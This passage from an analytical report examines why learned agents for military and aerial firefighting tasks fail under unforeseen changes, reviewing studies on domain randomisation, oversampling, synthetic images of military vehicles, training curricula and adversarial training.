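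The scoring of Scenario Zero gives some reward for caution. The agent gets 1 for destroying the store without losses, 0.5 for turning back without losses, and 0 for losing aircraft or running out of time. If an attack succeeds with probability p and otherwise loses the aircraft, its expected score is p, so the agent should turn back whenever p is below 0.5. The scoring also counts every decision to turn back as an accurate detection of the novelty, but an agent that turned back from every mission would score 0.5 each time without detecting anything.

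### A missile that flies 51 kilometres

Not every change needs a response. Chadwick and colleagues imagine an agent that models missiles as having a maximum range of 50 km and then encounters one that flies 51 km. They write that this is technically a novelty but most likely makes no difference to the agent.

To produce changes of different sizes, they propose drawing the missile's range from one of three normal distributions, with means of 50, 55 and 60 km and standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km. They call these easy, medium and hard, though their first tests use fixed values of 50, 55 and 60 km. The effect of a given range depends on the agent's route. If the route passes 52 km from a launcher, the missile can reach the agent in 16 percent of the easy draws, 88 percent of the medium ones and over 99 percent of the hard ones. If the agent's model uses a range of 50 km, half of the easy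 draws will not exceed it.

Chadwick and colleagues suggest that the 51 km missile might be a "nuisance novelty", a term from Boult and colleagues. In the original framework, however, a change that causes almost no regret is a "managed" novelty. A nuisance novelty is one for which the regret in the world clearly differs from the regret on the observed data, as it would for a launcher that no sensor can detect. Someone who knew where the launcher was would have flown around it, but no agent with the same sensor data could have done so.

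Boult and colleagues show that the size of a change can be a poor guide to its importance, which depends on whether the change alters the best action. Their example is CartPole, a standard control problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the pole's length did not hurt a near-optimal program, even though it kept using the old values in its calculations. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt it, because the force changed which way the program should push.

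A tester could therefore choose a measure of novelty that ignores changes irrelevant to the task, as *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) allows. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too confidently in advance what is relevant, and the missile example shows why. If training always sets the missile's range at 50 km and the reward penalises fuel use, the safe route that uses the least fuel runs just outside the 50 km line. A well-optimised agent will tend to find that route, and a missile with a 51 km range will then shoot it down, though it could not reach a less efficient agent that kept 5 km farther away.

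### Can developers foresee the unforeseen?

A longer missile range is an odd example of an unexpected event, because developers can anticipate it. Chadwick and colleagues call it "an obvious oversight" to assume that the range will never change. Developers can correct this oversight by, for instance, training the agent on ranges from 40 to 70 km, so that a 60 km missile is no longer unexpected.

The same reasoning leads to a general objection to Premise 2, which is that anyone who can write an event into a simulator has already foreseen it. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, define a novelty as any element of the environment that was absent from the agent's earlier training environments. Under this definition, an element stops being a novelty once the agent has trained on it. Boult and colleagues argue more formally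 that any theory that works by generating novelties must be incomplete, because the worlds it defines and the changes it can list form, "by definition, a closed world".

Generating the changes at random does not solve this problem. Molineaux and colleagues present a formal language for describing environments and the ways they can change, which they say can systematically provide infinitely many novelties without experts composing each one. But an infinite set of novelties can still leave out some kinds of events. For example, a generator that varies only the number, speed and range of missiles will never produce a false radio message.

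DARPA criticised research in which the same people develop a solution and invent the novelty, and it gave the two jobs to separate teams. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes one of the resulting generators, which inserts novelties into Monopoly. A fair test needs changes that the agent's developers haven't foreseen, and separate teams make this possible. However, the generator's developers have still foreseen each change, or at least the set of changes it came from.

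Generators also need a filter, since most conceivable changes are absurd. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, separate what is conceptually possible from what is realistic and from what is practically important. Chadwick and colleagues want events to stay "reasonable and realistic". Such a filter is sensible when simulator time is limited, but it admits only events that its designers already find plausible.

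The objection that developers cannot train a system on events they cannot foresee applies fully only to new events. Developers can foresee rare events by definition. They can also record an event that nobody foresaw and train the system on it afterwards, although someone has to suffer the event first. For hostile events, a simulated opponent can find moves that no planner listed, if the simulator allows them.

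### Learning to cope in general

Defenders of Premise 2 can concede that no list of novelties is complete and reply that it need not be. Suppose an agent trains on thousands of battles, and something changes partway through each one, such as the missile range, a sensor or the rules for opening fire. The agent may learn a way of coping that does not depend on the particular change, because in every case events stop matching its predictions. An agent that had learned to pull back and reassess after a loss in a supposedly safe place would do better in Scenario Zero, even if no training battle had included a longer-range missile.

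Langley's analysis suggests which parts of such a skill could carry over to new kinds of change. He divides the task into performing the mission, monitoring for anomalies, diagnosing their cause and repairing the faulty part of the agent's knowledge. Monitoring is the most likely to carry over, because a failed prediction looks similar whatever caused it. Repair is less likely to, because an agent needs different knowledge to deal with a decoy than with a strong crosswind. An agent trained to cope with change in general might therefore detect when it should turn back but still be unable to complete the mission.

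Too much sensitivity to change is also dangerous. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues discuss an underwater vehicle's planning system, which engineers developed in a simulator where every change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the vehicle's situation. At sea, many different readings mean the same thing for the plan. A system that assumes otherwise tends to keep reporting discrepancies and can get stuck replanning, so the vehicle freezes or drifts off course. New logic that grouped the readings fixed the problem. An agent trained on constant surprises could develop the same fault and abandon missions in which nothing important had changed.

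An experiment with three agents, each trained on the same number of simulated battles, could help decide between the objection and the reply. The first agent would see only the original scenario. The second would see many kinds of change, such as longer missile ranges, failed sensors and new no-fire zones, but never a decoy launcher. The third would train on decoys, to show how well an agent can do with that preparation. A separate team would then introduce decoys partway through a series of battles and count how many aircraft each agent lost before it adapted.

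If the second agent lost far fewer aircraft than the first when facing a kind of change withheld from training, it would have learned something general. If it did better only on the kinds of change it had trained on, the objection would stand. The experiment must withhold a whole kind of change, because an agent that trained on ranges from 40 to 70 km and then handled a 65 km missile would only have shown that it can fill in gaps between familiar values. Repeating the experiment with five, ten and twenty kinds of change in training would show whether the benefit keeps growing or levels off. The tests should also include unchanged missions, because an agent could look better at coping with change simply by turning back more often.

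Langley proposes similar measurements. His "novelty response curve" plots an agent's performance over time and marks when something new enters the environment. The curve should fall after each change and rise again as the agent adapts. He recommends averaging over tens of trials and separately measuring how soon an agent detects a change and how fast it improves afterwards. His paper sets out a research programme but reports no results. Even a clear success would leave some doubt, because the withheld changes would still come from a simulator that people wrote.

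### Which surprises could planners have listed in 1999?

Chadwick and colleagues take their real example from Operation Allied Force, NATO's 1999 bombing campaign against Serbia during the Kosovo war. Citing a 2001 RAND study, they describe three surprises. Serbian troops were more steadfast and better equipped than NATO expected. They relied heavily on surface-to-air missiles and anti-aircraft guns, which forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned and made targets harder to locate. They also used missiles with radar emission control, which limits a radar's transmissions to make it harder for the enemy to find.

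The missiles and guns are the easiest of these to list, since both were familiar weapons. A simulator that models how altitude affects a sensor's view of the ground would also produce the resulting effect on target location.

Emission control was a hostile event because it exploits an attacker's reliance on radar signals. Planners could probably have listed it too. A radar crew facing weapons that home in on radars has an obvious reason to switch off its radar, and an experienced officer playing the Serbian side in an exercise might well have tried it.

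The troops' steadfastness is hard to simulate. A scenario writer can say in one line that the enemy holds out longer than expected, but a simulator would have to represent how soldiers and their leaders respond to weeks of bombing. Probasco and colleagues doubt that simulated data can capture such human decisions well.

None of the three was strictly new, because determined troops, anti-aircraft guns and silent radars all existed before 1999. This suggests that many military surprises are easier to list in advance than the objection to Premise 2 implies. But hindsight makes any surprise look that way, and Chadwick and colleagues' brief account does not cover what NATO's planners had considered. The planners may have thought of all three and judged them unlikely.

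Underestimating how often an event happens can do almost as much harm to a learned system as leaving the event out. If developers make silent radars very rare in the simulator, training on average reward will teach the agent little about handling them. If the simulator's radars never switch off, the agent can learn to find launchers by their signals alone, and training on more of the same battles will not correct this.

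## Training on rare and varied scenarios

Developers who know about a rare event still need enough examples of it for training, and recording more missions is a slow way to get them. If an event has probability p of happening in each mission, and missions are independent, the chance that n missions contain no example is (1 − p)^n. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 37 percent chance that 10,000 recorded missions contain no example. A force would have to record about 30,000 missions to have a 95 percent chance of capturing the event at least once, and about a million to expect 100 examples.

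A simulator runs missions much faster than real operations, but rare events remain just as rare if it generates them at their natural rate. An event that occurs once in 10,000 missions would appear about 15 times in 150,000 simulated missions, and those 15 missions would have almost no influence on the average reward. Developers therefore change the training distribution by showing the system rare cases more often, varying the simulator's settings, creating new cases, or putting the scenarios in a particular order.

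### Oversampling and importance weights

Suppose decoys make up 1 in 1,000 of the apparent launchers a recogniser will see in use. If its developers oversample decoys, so that they fill half of every batch of training images, the recogniser can no longer score well on average by ignoring them. The drawback is that it also learns to treat decoys as far more common than they are.

Imagine a visual cue that is 100 times as likely to appear on a decoy as on a real launcher. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule,

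odds of a decoy given the cue = odds before seeing the cue × likelihood ratio

Suppose a cue appears on half of all decoys and on 0.5 percent of real launchers. If half the objects in training are decoys, an object with the cue has a 99 percent probability of being a decoy. If in use only 1 in 1,000 objects is a decoy, that probability is about 9 percent. Among 100,000 objects in use, the cue would appear on 50 decoys and about 500 launchers. A recogniser that dismissed every object with the cue would dismiss about 500 launchers to avoid 50 decoys, and it would be 99 percent confident each time.

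Developers can undo the distortion by dividing the recogniser's odds by 999, provided they know how common decoys are in the field, but the enemy controls that frequency. If half of all apparent launchers become decoys, the uncorrected 99 percent is right and the corrected figure is too low. A sensible design would keep the assumed frequency as a separate setting that intelligence officers can change without retraining the recogniser.

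Commanders sometimes want this distortion. Raising decoys from 1 in 1,000 to half of the training cases has the same effect as keeping the natural mix and counting a mistake on a decoy as 999 times as bad as a mistake on a launcher. That ratio seems absurd for decoys, but something like it might be right if the rare objects were ambulances. Either way, somebody should choose the ratio deliberately rather than let it depend on how an engineer happened to fill the training batches.

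Importance weighting leaves the images as they are and multiplies the loss on each one by a weight,

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

where P(x) is how common that kind of image is in training and Q(x) how common it is in use. The weighted average loss on the training data then estimates the ordinary average loss in the field. In the earlier example, where snow makes up 1 percent of the training images and 80 percent of the images in a winter campaign, each snow image gets a weight of 80 and each dry-ground image a weight of about 0.2.

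Weighting the training data does not add information to it. The effective size of a weighted sample is commonly estimated as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example. For 10,000 images of which 100 show snow, this gives 156, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an average over 156 images from the winter campaign itself. Weighting also cannot help with events that are missing from the training data.

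Importance weights may also have little lasting effect on large neural networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) tested weighting on artificial data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The results agreed with an earlier paper's conclusion that weighting matters early in training but that its effect then fades. A plausible reason is that a large network eventually fits every training example almost perfectly, so the loss on each is close to zero and stays close to zero even when multiplied by 80. These were small experiments on civilian pictures, but they suggest that developers who have eight photographs of a rare vehicle will gain little by showing them to the network a thousand times, and that they need more varied examples instead.

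### Randomising the simulator

For agents that learn in a simulator, the usual source of variety is domain randomisation. Before each simulated mission, the simulator draws a set of settings ξ, such as the aircraft's mass or the strength of the wind, from ranges that the developers have chosen. The agent flies the mission, training adjusts the policy, and the simulator draws new settings for the next one. Training therefore raises the average reward over all the settings:

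J(π) = E_ξ[ E( Σ γ^t r_t | ξ ) ]

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives typical ranges for racing drones. The simulator varied thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10 percent either way and mass by up to 5 percent, and it delayed the drone's response to commands by up to 40 milliseconds. It also shifted the starting position by up to half a metre horizontally and tilted the drone by up to 20 degrees. This variation makes the agent react to what the drone is doing, instead of memorising a sequence of control movements that works for only one drone from one starting point. The resulting policies flew real drones without further training.

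Variety in training can make an agent too cautious. An agent that trains against missiles with ranges between 40 and 70 km, and can't tell which kind it is facing, has to stay 70 km from all of them to be safe, so it will turn back from targets it could have attacked. An agent with some memory can do better by working out the missile's range from what happens during the mission, but only if it gets the evidence before a missile hits it.

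Independent draws also rarely produce bad combinations. If a simulator draws six settings independently and evenly from their ranges, only one mission in a million will have all six in the worst tenth of their ranges. But accidents often happen only when several things go wrong at once, as in the loss of the Tornado in 2003. To train an agent on such cases, developers have to make the settings vary together or oversample the bad combinations.

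Much of the training time can go to settings that the agent has already mastered. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes domain randomisation as the simplest way to help an agent generalise, and adds a controller that replaces tasks with new ones when the agent is no longer learning much from them.

### Synthetic images of rare targets

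Developers can also make images to train recognition systems. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, collected 959 web photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, including the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 personnel carrier. They trained a detector on only 8 or 24 photographs of each type and tested it on 449 others.

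They then added 150 artificial images per vehicle from each of several sources. One source was pictures rendered from detailed 3D models. Another was FLUX, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. FLUX had been trained on few images of military vehicles, so the team first fine-tuned a separate copy for each vehicle on the same 8 or 24 photographs. For a third source, the team used outlines from the 3D models to make FLUX draw the vehicle from a chosen viewpoint.

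The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more vehicles, identifies them correctly and raises fewer false alarms. The maximum is 100, and each score is the average of three training runs.

| Images used in training | 8 photographs per vehicle | 24 photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| FLUX images only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Photographs and FLUX images | 70.9 | 85.9 |
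| Photographs and FLUX images with outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Photographs and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Photographs, FLUX images with outlines and 3D renderings | 82.7 | 89.3 |

With 8 photographs of each vehicle, the best mixture of artificial images raised the score by about 20 points. Adding 16 more photographs of each vehicle did just as well without artificial images, so in this experiment 300 artificial images helped about as much as 16 real ones. For a vehicle that nobody has photographed, the relevant score is much lower: a detector trained on the 3D renderings alone scored 26.6. Those renderings showed real vehicles whose shape was known, whereas a 3D model of a secret weapon would be partly guesswork.

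The experiment tested learning from few examples more than handling unexpected events. The test photographs came from the same web collection as the training photographs, and most were close-ups, so the experiment didn't measure how well the detector would work in a new theatre or from a drone at long range. The team also used more than the "8 photographs" per vehicle, because it used 10 others to help choose which version of each detector to keep.

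When Fokkinga and colleagues asked FLUX for a vehicle seen from the front at an angle and half hidden by boulders, it tended to draw the vehicle in plain view, from the front or slightly to one side. A generator like this mostly supplies common views rather than rare ones. The outlines corrected this but gave no clear benefit with 24 photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues suspect that the views FLUX tended to produce happened to match those in the test photographs. If so, the unusual viewpoints might have helped more on a harder test.

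Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), including one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, review the wider research in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*. Several studies they cite found that making synthetic images more varied helped more than making them more realistic. Others found, as the TNO experiment did, that adding a few real images made a large difference. One possible explanation is that a detector can learn to rely on flaws that synthetic images share, such as too little fine texture, and that these flaws stop being a reliable cue once training includes a few real images. Hofmeijer and colleagues also warn that more varied training data may still not cover the conditions in which a detector is used. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) is more pessimistic. It cites a study in which training on generated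 images gave worse results than comparable training on real ones, and advises armed forces to add such images "only with great caution".

### Ordering scenarios in a curriculum

Some tasks are so hard that an untrained agent never succeeds by accident. If every attempt fails in much the same way, the scores hardly differ and training has nothing to reinforce. A curriculum avoids this by starting with easy versions of the task.

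*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a ten-stage training curriculum for an aircraft that has to catch another aircraft using a single camera. In the first stage the target is close, slow and not accelerating, so the agent mainly learns to fly. The program checks the agent's record every 1,000 training flights, and once the agent intercepts 75 percent of its targets, the best version so far moves up a stage. By the end, the agent has to chase distant, manoeuvring targets through wind and turbulence while flying aircraft whose properties vary at random. A policy trained with this curriculum later flew a real aircraft. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) uses a three-level curriculum because an agent trained on the full task from the start got stuck in a local optimum, a way of flying that no small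 change would improve, although much better ways existed.

The later stages of these curricula still use the earlier skills, since an agent has to fly the aircraft to catch a fast target. Military scenarios often don't build on each other like this. If an agent trains on jamming for a month and then on decoys for a month, the second month doesn't reward it for responding well to jamming. Neural networks tend to lose skills that training no longer rewards, which researchers call forgetting.

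### An experiment with simulated wildfires

The most thorough recent comparison of narrow and varied training for a mission coordinator concerns aerial firefighting, not combat. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, October 2026) trained a policy to coordinate ten aircraft in a simulator from the German Aerospace Center. Every ten simulated minutes, the policy assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas or building a line around the fire, and the aircraft picks its own target based on that tactic. A mission ends when the fire is out, when it spreads beyond the 10 by 10 km area, or after 24 hours.

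The score starts at 1. The simulator subtracts the average of four kinds of damage (burnt area, cost, emissions and deaths), each measured as a fraction of the worst possible, and then subtracts 1 if the fire escapes. A contained fire therefore scores close to 1 and an escaped one 0 or less, so the average score mostly reflects the share of fires the aircraft contain.

Training used two scenarios. Palisades, modelled on the California fire of January 2025, is easy, and even random tactics contain 88 percent of its fires. Pyrenees, an invented fire near a mountain town, is very hard for a fleet of this size, and random tactics contain only 5.5 percent. Each fire starts at a random point within a region of 4 square kilometres. One policy trained only on Palisades, another only on Pyrenees, and a third on both together. Each policy had 150,000 training episodes, which the third split between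 the two scenarios.

Çetinkaya and colleagues then froze the policies and ran them on the same 1,000 fires per scenario, with identical starting points and weather. They also ran two baselines on these fires: random tactics, and a fixed rule that sends the seaplanes to protect urban areas and the smaller electric aircraft to protect water sources. Finally, they tested the policies and both baselines on Salamis, a Greek island that none of the policies had trained on.

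| Average score | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

Skill transferred from the hard scenario to the easier ones, but not the reverse. The policy trained on Pyrenees, the hard scenario, lost little in Palisades. Çetinkaya and colleagues call this gap of 0.029 statistically insignificant in one passage, but their paired test gives p = 0.0012. The policy trained on Palisades did no better than random tactics in Pyrenees and had the lowest score of all on Salamis.

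The Palisades policy scored lower in Pyrenees mostly because the fires there were harder. Its score dropped by 1.085 between the two scenarios, but the best score in the table also dropped by 0.955, so the policy's regret rose by only 0.13. Salamis is the clearer case of brittleness, because the mixed policy scored 0.824 there and the Palisades policy scored 0.443 lower.

Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that an easy scenario puts little pressure on a policy to learn good tactics, since most fires go out whatever it does. This is plausible, but their figures give it only limited support. By the end of training, the Palisades policy had gained 0.103 over random tactics in its own scenario and the Pyrenees policy 0.112, so both had improved by about the same amount. The scenarios also differ in terrain, vegetation and prevailing wind, and with only one easy and one hard training scenario, nobody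 can tell whether difficulty or some other difference made what the Pyrenees policy learned transfer better.

The mixed policy matched each specialist in its own scenario with about half as much training there, and it did best on Salamis. Matching the specialists is less impressive, however, because every policy receives a label that identifies the scenario. The mixed policy could in principle have learned two separate sets of tactics and used the label to choose between them. A commander's software would not get a label for the kind of war it was in. The Salamis result is better evidence of a general skill, since that scenario's label never appeared in the policy's training.

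In a further test, Çetinkaya and colleagues narrowed the training by retraining the Pyrenees policy on fires that always started at the same point. The policy scored 0.927 on those fires but −0.069 when the starting point varied. Most of this drop again came from difficulty, because a fire at the fixed point was containable and most of the others were not. The best policy scored only 0.018 on the varied fires, so the narrow training accounts for just 0.087 of the drop. The narrowly trained policy still beat random tactics and the fixed rule. The training score was more dangerous than the drop, because anyone who saw only the 0.927 would have thought this policy far better than the one that scored 0.017.

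Every method did worse in harsher weather. The team raised the temperature by 5 °C, cut the humidity by 10 percentage points and increased the wind by 20 percent, without retraining the policies. In Palisades, the three trained policies fell from 0.943–0.973 to 0.326–0.380. The fixed rule fell to 0.148 and random tactics to 0.116, so the mixed policy's lead over the better of the two grew from 0.113 to 0.232. In Pyrenees, where the weather overwhelmed the aircraft, that lead shrank from 0.106 to 0.039. The trained policies thus kept an advantage in weather they had not been trained on, but performed poorly in absolute terms. Because no policy was trained in harsh weather, the experiment cannot show whether more varied training would have recovered some of the loss or whether ten aircraft were too few.

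The order of training also mattered. A policy trained on 75,000 Palisades fires and then 75,000 Pyrenees fires scored 0.941 in Palisades and −0.006 in Pyrenees. The policy that never trained in Palisades had scored 0.943 there, so the earlier Palisades training gave no visible benefit, which is consistent with forgetting. A policy trained on 25,000 Palisades fires and then 125,000 Pyrenees fires scored 0.948 in Palisades and 0.015 in Pyrenees, still below the mixed policy in both.

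Forgetting can't explain why the even split also did worse in Pyrenees, which came last in training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, may be responsible. In the main runs it fell steadily to zero over the 150,000 episodes. If the sequential runs followed the same schedule, it had halved before the first Pyrenees fire.

These results may not carry over well to war. The policies had perfect information about the fire, the aircraft always followed the policies' tactics, and a fire does not adapt to defeat them as an enemy would. Three scenarios are also too few to show how the benefit of variety grows as developers add more.

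Çetinkaya and colleagues report one training run per policy and mention no repeats with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting values and the chance events in its training. Their significance tests compare particular trained networks over many fires, so they do not show that retraining with the same methods would produce the same ranking. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on Salamis, but it could easily explain the differences between training orders, some of which are below 0.02.

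### Fighter agents on unfamiliar aircraft

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. In a comparable test, Sun and Tan, who works at China's Air Force Engineering University, trained one policy only on the F-16 and another on five aircraft. Each policy then fought 960 duels in every aircraft against an opponent that followed fixed rules.

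The policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and decides whether to fire. A conventional controller turns those choices into movements of the rudder, throttle and other controls. Sun and Tan ran the duels once with a controller tuned to each aircraft and once with the F-16's controller in every aircraft.

| Wins, in percent | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
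| Trained on F-16, matching controller | 52.8 | 47.4 | 22.0 | 80.1 | 32.5 |
| Trained on F-16, F-16 controller | 53.1 | 24.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Trained on all five, matching controller | 65.9 | 52.9 | 33.5 | 77.1 | 47.1 |
| Trained on all five, F-16 controller | 65.6 | 35.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 |

On the four aircraft it had never flown, the F-16 policy won 45.5 percent of its duels when using controllers that engineers had tuned for each aircraft, and 13.2 percent without them. Its success on unfamiliar aircraft therefore came mostly from the controllers. Training on all five aircraft produced a smaller gain, raising the average win rate with matching controllers from 47.0 to 55.3 percent.

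The most surprising result is that the policy trained on five aircraft beat the F-16 specialist by 13 points in the F-16 itself. In the four unfamiliar aircraft, the specialist was on average 8 points behind the better of the two policies. With matching controllers, then, the specialist was not brittle by the stricter definition, because it was no further behind in new aircraft than in its own. It was a weaker policy overall, and training on varied aircraft seems to have improved general skill.

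Sun and Tan did not test whether a policy trained on four aircraft could fly a fifth, which is the most important test for the argument about generalisation. The opponent's rules also never changed. They had only summary figures from older runs, with no repeats using different seeds, and they present the results as evidence for their simulator, not for a training method.

Agents trained in simulators have also flown real fighters. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* describes Centaur, an agent built by the company Helsing and at first trained and tested on Gripen simulation data. Centaur took control of a Gripen E over the Baltic in May and June 2025. According to Airframer, the testers changed speeds, angles and starting positions on the third flight to see whether it could adapt. Breaking Defense reports that its opponent on that flight was a real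 Gripen D. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, after earlier flights in a one-off test aircraft. A month later, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported 27 intercepts over eight flights, using live sensor data instead of simulated targets. These demonstrations did not compare agents with more and less varied training, so they don't show how much the variety contributed.

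### Synthetic data and rare catastrophes

*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) argues that synthetic data can prepare a system for disasters that have never happened. Software that supports high command must above all not miss the outbreak of a major war, but no data exist on future wars. The paper therefore calls synthetic data "the only realistic method" of training for them.

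Simpson and colleagues also argue that the method is risky. A detailed model of a theatre of war is very hard to validate, and a system tuned to its scenarios may be reliable only in those scenarios. A more abstract model depends on how the officers who built it expect the enemy to fight. If the enemy does something else, the system will misclassify the new move as one it was trained on, without flagging any uncertainty.

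They are right about the second danger, and the decoy calculation points to another. Suppose a warning system trains on synthetic data in which half the cases end in an attack, and learns a pattern that is 100 times as likely before an attack as at other times. When that pattern appears, the system will estimate a 99 percent chance of attack. If real attacks come on one day in 10,000, the true chance is about 1 percent. Analysts could correct the frequency of decoys by counting wrecks, but so few major wars have broken out that any similar correction for them would rest on somebody's judgement.

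Synthetic cases also need correct answers, which planning problems do not come with. Developers of a language model for planning can invent thousands of crises, and today's models could probably write more varied enemy plans than a small team of officers could have in 2021, but developers still need a way to determine the best response to each crisis. A model trained on staff officers' judgments learns their doctrine, while one trained on wargame results learns that game's assumptions about how people behave under attack.

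As with simulation in general, training on rare scenarios is most likely to reduce brittleness where physics decides the outcome. An air defence system that trains on simulated volleys of a faster missile should be better prepared for a real one. But if synthetic crises all rest on the same wrong assumption about whether a government will back down, bluff or strike first, training on a thousand of them would only reinforce the error.

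## Training against an opponent that looks for weaknesses

Random variation seldom produces the worst conditions, because these require several settings to be unfavourable at once. Adversarial training replaces random selection with an opponent that learns which conditions to choose. The opponent earns reward when the agent fails, so it learns to favour combinations that cause failure, and the agent then practises on those. The method appeals to people who doubt that planners can list surprises in advance, because developers only have to specify what the opponent may do.

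### The min-max objective

Let J(π, α) be the agent's expected total reward when the agent follows policy π and the opponent follows policy α. Ordinary training raises J against whatever opponent the simulator contains. Adversarial training looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max_π min_{α ∈ A} J(π, α)

The inner minimum is the agent's result against the opponent that hurts it most, and the outer maximum picks the policy with the best such result. A is the set of opponents that the developers allow. The agent will learn nothing about false radar returns if A contains only changes in the wind, but if A includes winds that no aircraft can survive, the best policy may be to stay on the ground.

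Nobody can calculate the inner minimum exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it by training the agent and the opponent alternately. They freeze the opponent and train the agent against it. Then they freeze the agent and train the opponent, usually on the agent's reward with the sign reversed. They repeat this until neither side improves or the computing budget runs out.

When the system and its opponent train in turns, they can cycle through the same strategies. In an invented example, an air defence battery can cover either the northern or the southern approach to a base, and a raid succeeds only on the uncovered side. If the battery covers the north, the opponent learns to attack from the south, the battery learns to cover the south, and the opponent returns to the north. The battery stops every raid after its own turn and none after the opponent's. The solution to the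 min-max problem is to choose a side at random each day, which stops half the raids on average whatever the opponent does. Keeping past opponents in the training helps because a battery that stops covering the north then loses to the earlier northern raids.

A policy's exploitability is the gap between the min-max value and the policy's result against its worst opponent. A battery that always covers the north stops no raids from the south, although it could have guaranteed stopping half of all raids, so its exploitability is 50 percentage points. In complicated games, nobody can be sure of having found the worst opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out that a trained attacker therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. An attacker that wins has found a real weakness, but if it loses, a better attacker might still have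 won.

### Disturbances within fixed limits

In the mildest form of adversarial training, the opponent controls a disturbance, such as wind or sensor error, within limits that the developers set. The standard version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL).

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) used RARL to train a controller that keeps a small drone on a set path. The opponent could alter the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments on the drone. The limits on how far and how fast each coefficient could change came from flight data. For comparison, the team trained other controllers on random changes within the same limits. Each row of the table gives the average for four controllers, each tested on 1,000 simulated flights.

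| Training | Mean distance from path (m) | Largest distance from path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes, 100 rounds | 4.76 | 8.50 |
| Random changes, 500 rounds | 4.94 | 8.81 |
| Learned opponent, 100 rounds | 5.83 | 10.85 |
| Learned opponent, 500 rounds | 4.21 | 6.46 |

With 500 rounds of training, the learned opponent produced the best controllers. Their mean error was 12 percent lower and their largest error 24 percent lower than with the better of the two random methods. An objective that concentrates on the worst case should reduce the largest error more than the mean. But the controllers that had only 100 rounds against the learned opponent were the worst of all, probably because they faced a capable opponent before they had learned to fly well. Each round also takes about twice as much simulation as a round with random changes, because the opponent needs simulated flights of its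 own.

The test disturbances came from an opponent that the team had trained against a different, conventional controller. This kept the comparison fair, since the opponent had not adapted to either group, but the experiment did not test the finished controllers against an opponent trained to defeat them. The disturbances also stayed within the limits used in training. In the flight that Marquis and colleagues show in detail, the opponent mostly pushed the coefficients to those limits, so the choice of limits largely determined what the controllers practised. A damaged wing could change the coefficients by much more.

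### Overfitting to a familiar opponent

An enemy pilot can do far more than disturb the airflow, so developers want a capable opponent for training. They often use self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. The opponent improves along with the agent, so it is never far too strong or too weak. When the two sides have different jobs, such as pursuer and evader, developers similarly train two policies against each other.

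In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a simulated drone carrying a net to catch another drone that was learning to escape. They compared it with two conventional pursuers that follow fixed rules. Pure pursuit flies straight at the target, and proportional navigation, a method from missile guidance, steers towards where the target is heading. Each pairing flew 10,000 times in a large arena.

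| Targets caught, in percent | Learned evader | Hovering drone |
|---|---|---|
| Learned pursuer | 66.5 | 20.7 |
| Pure pursuit | 24.6 | 100 |
| Proportional navigation | 49.2 | 97.5 |

The learned pursuer was the best of the three against the opponent it had trained with, but very poor against a target that did not move. Its regret rose from zero to 79 points, so it was brittle by the stricter definition. Gavin and colleagues suggest that the evader always tried to get away during training, so the pursuer had probably never met a stationary target. The pursuer also had no memory and observed only the target's current position and velocity, so it could not tell that the target had been still for several seconds. A pursuer trained and tested in a smaller arena, where the walls restricted the evader's movements, caught 90.7 percent of hovering drones.

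Adding hovering targets to the training would probably fix this fault. But a developer who has watched the pursuer chase down a fast, dodging drone may not think to test it on a hovering one.

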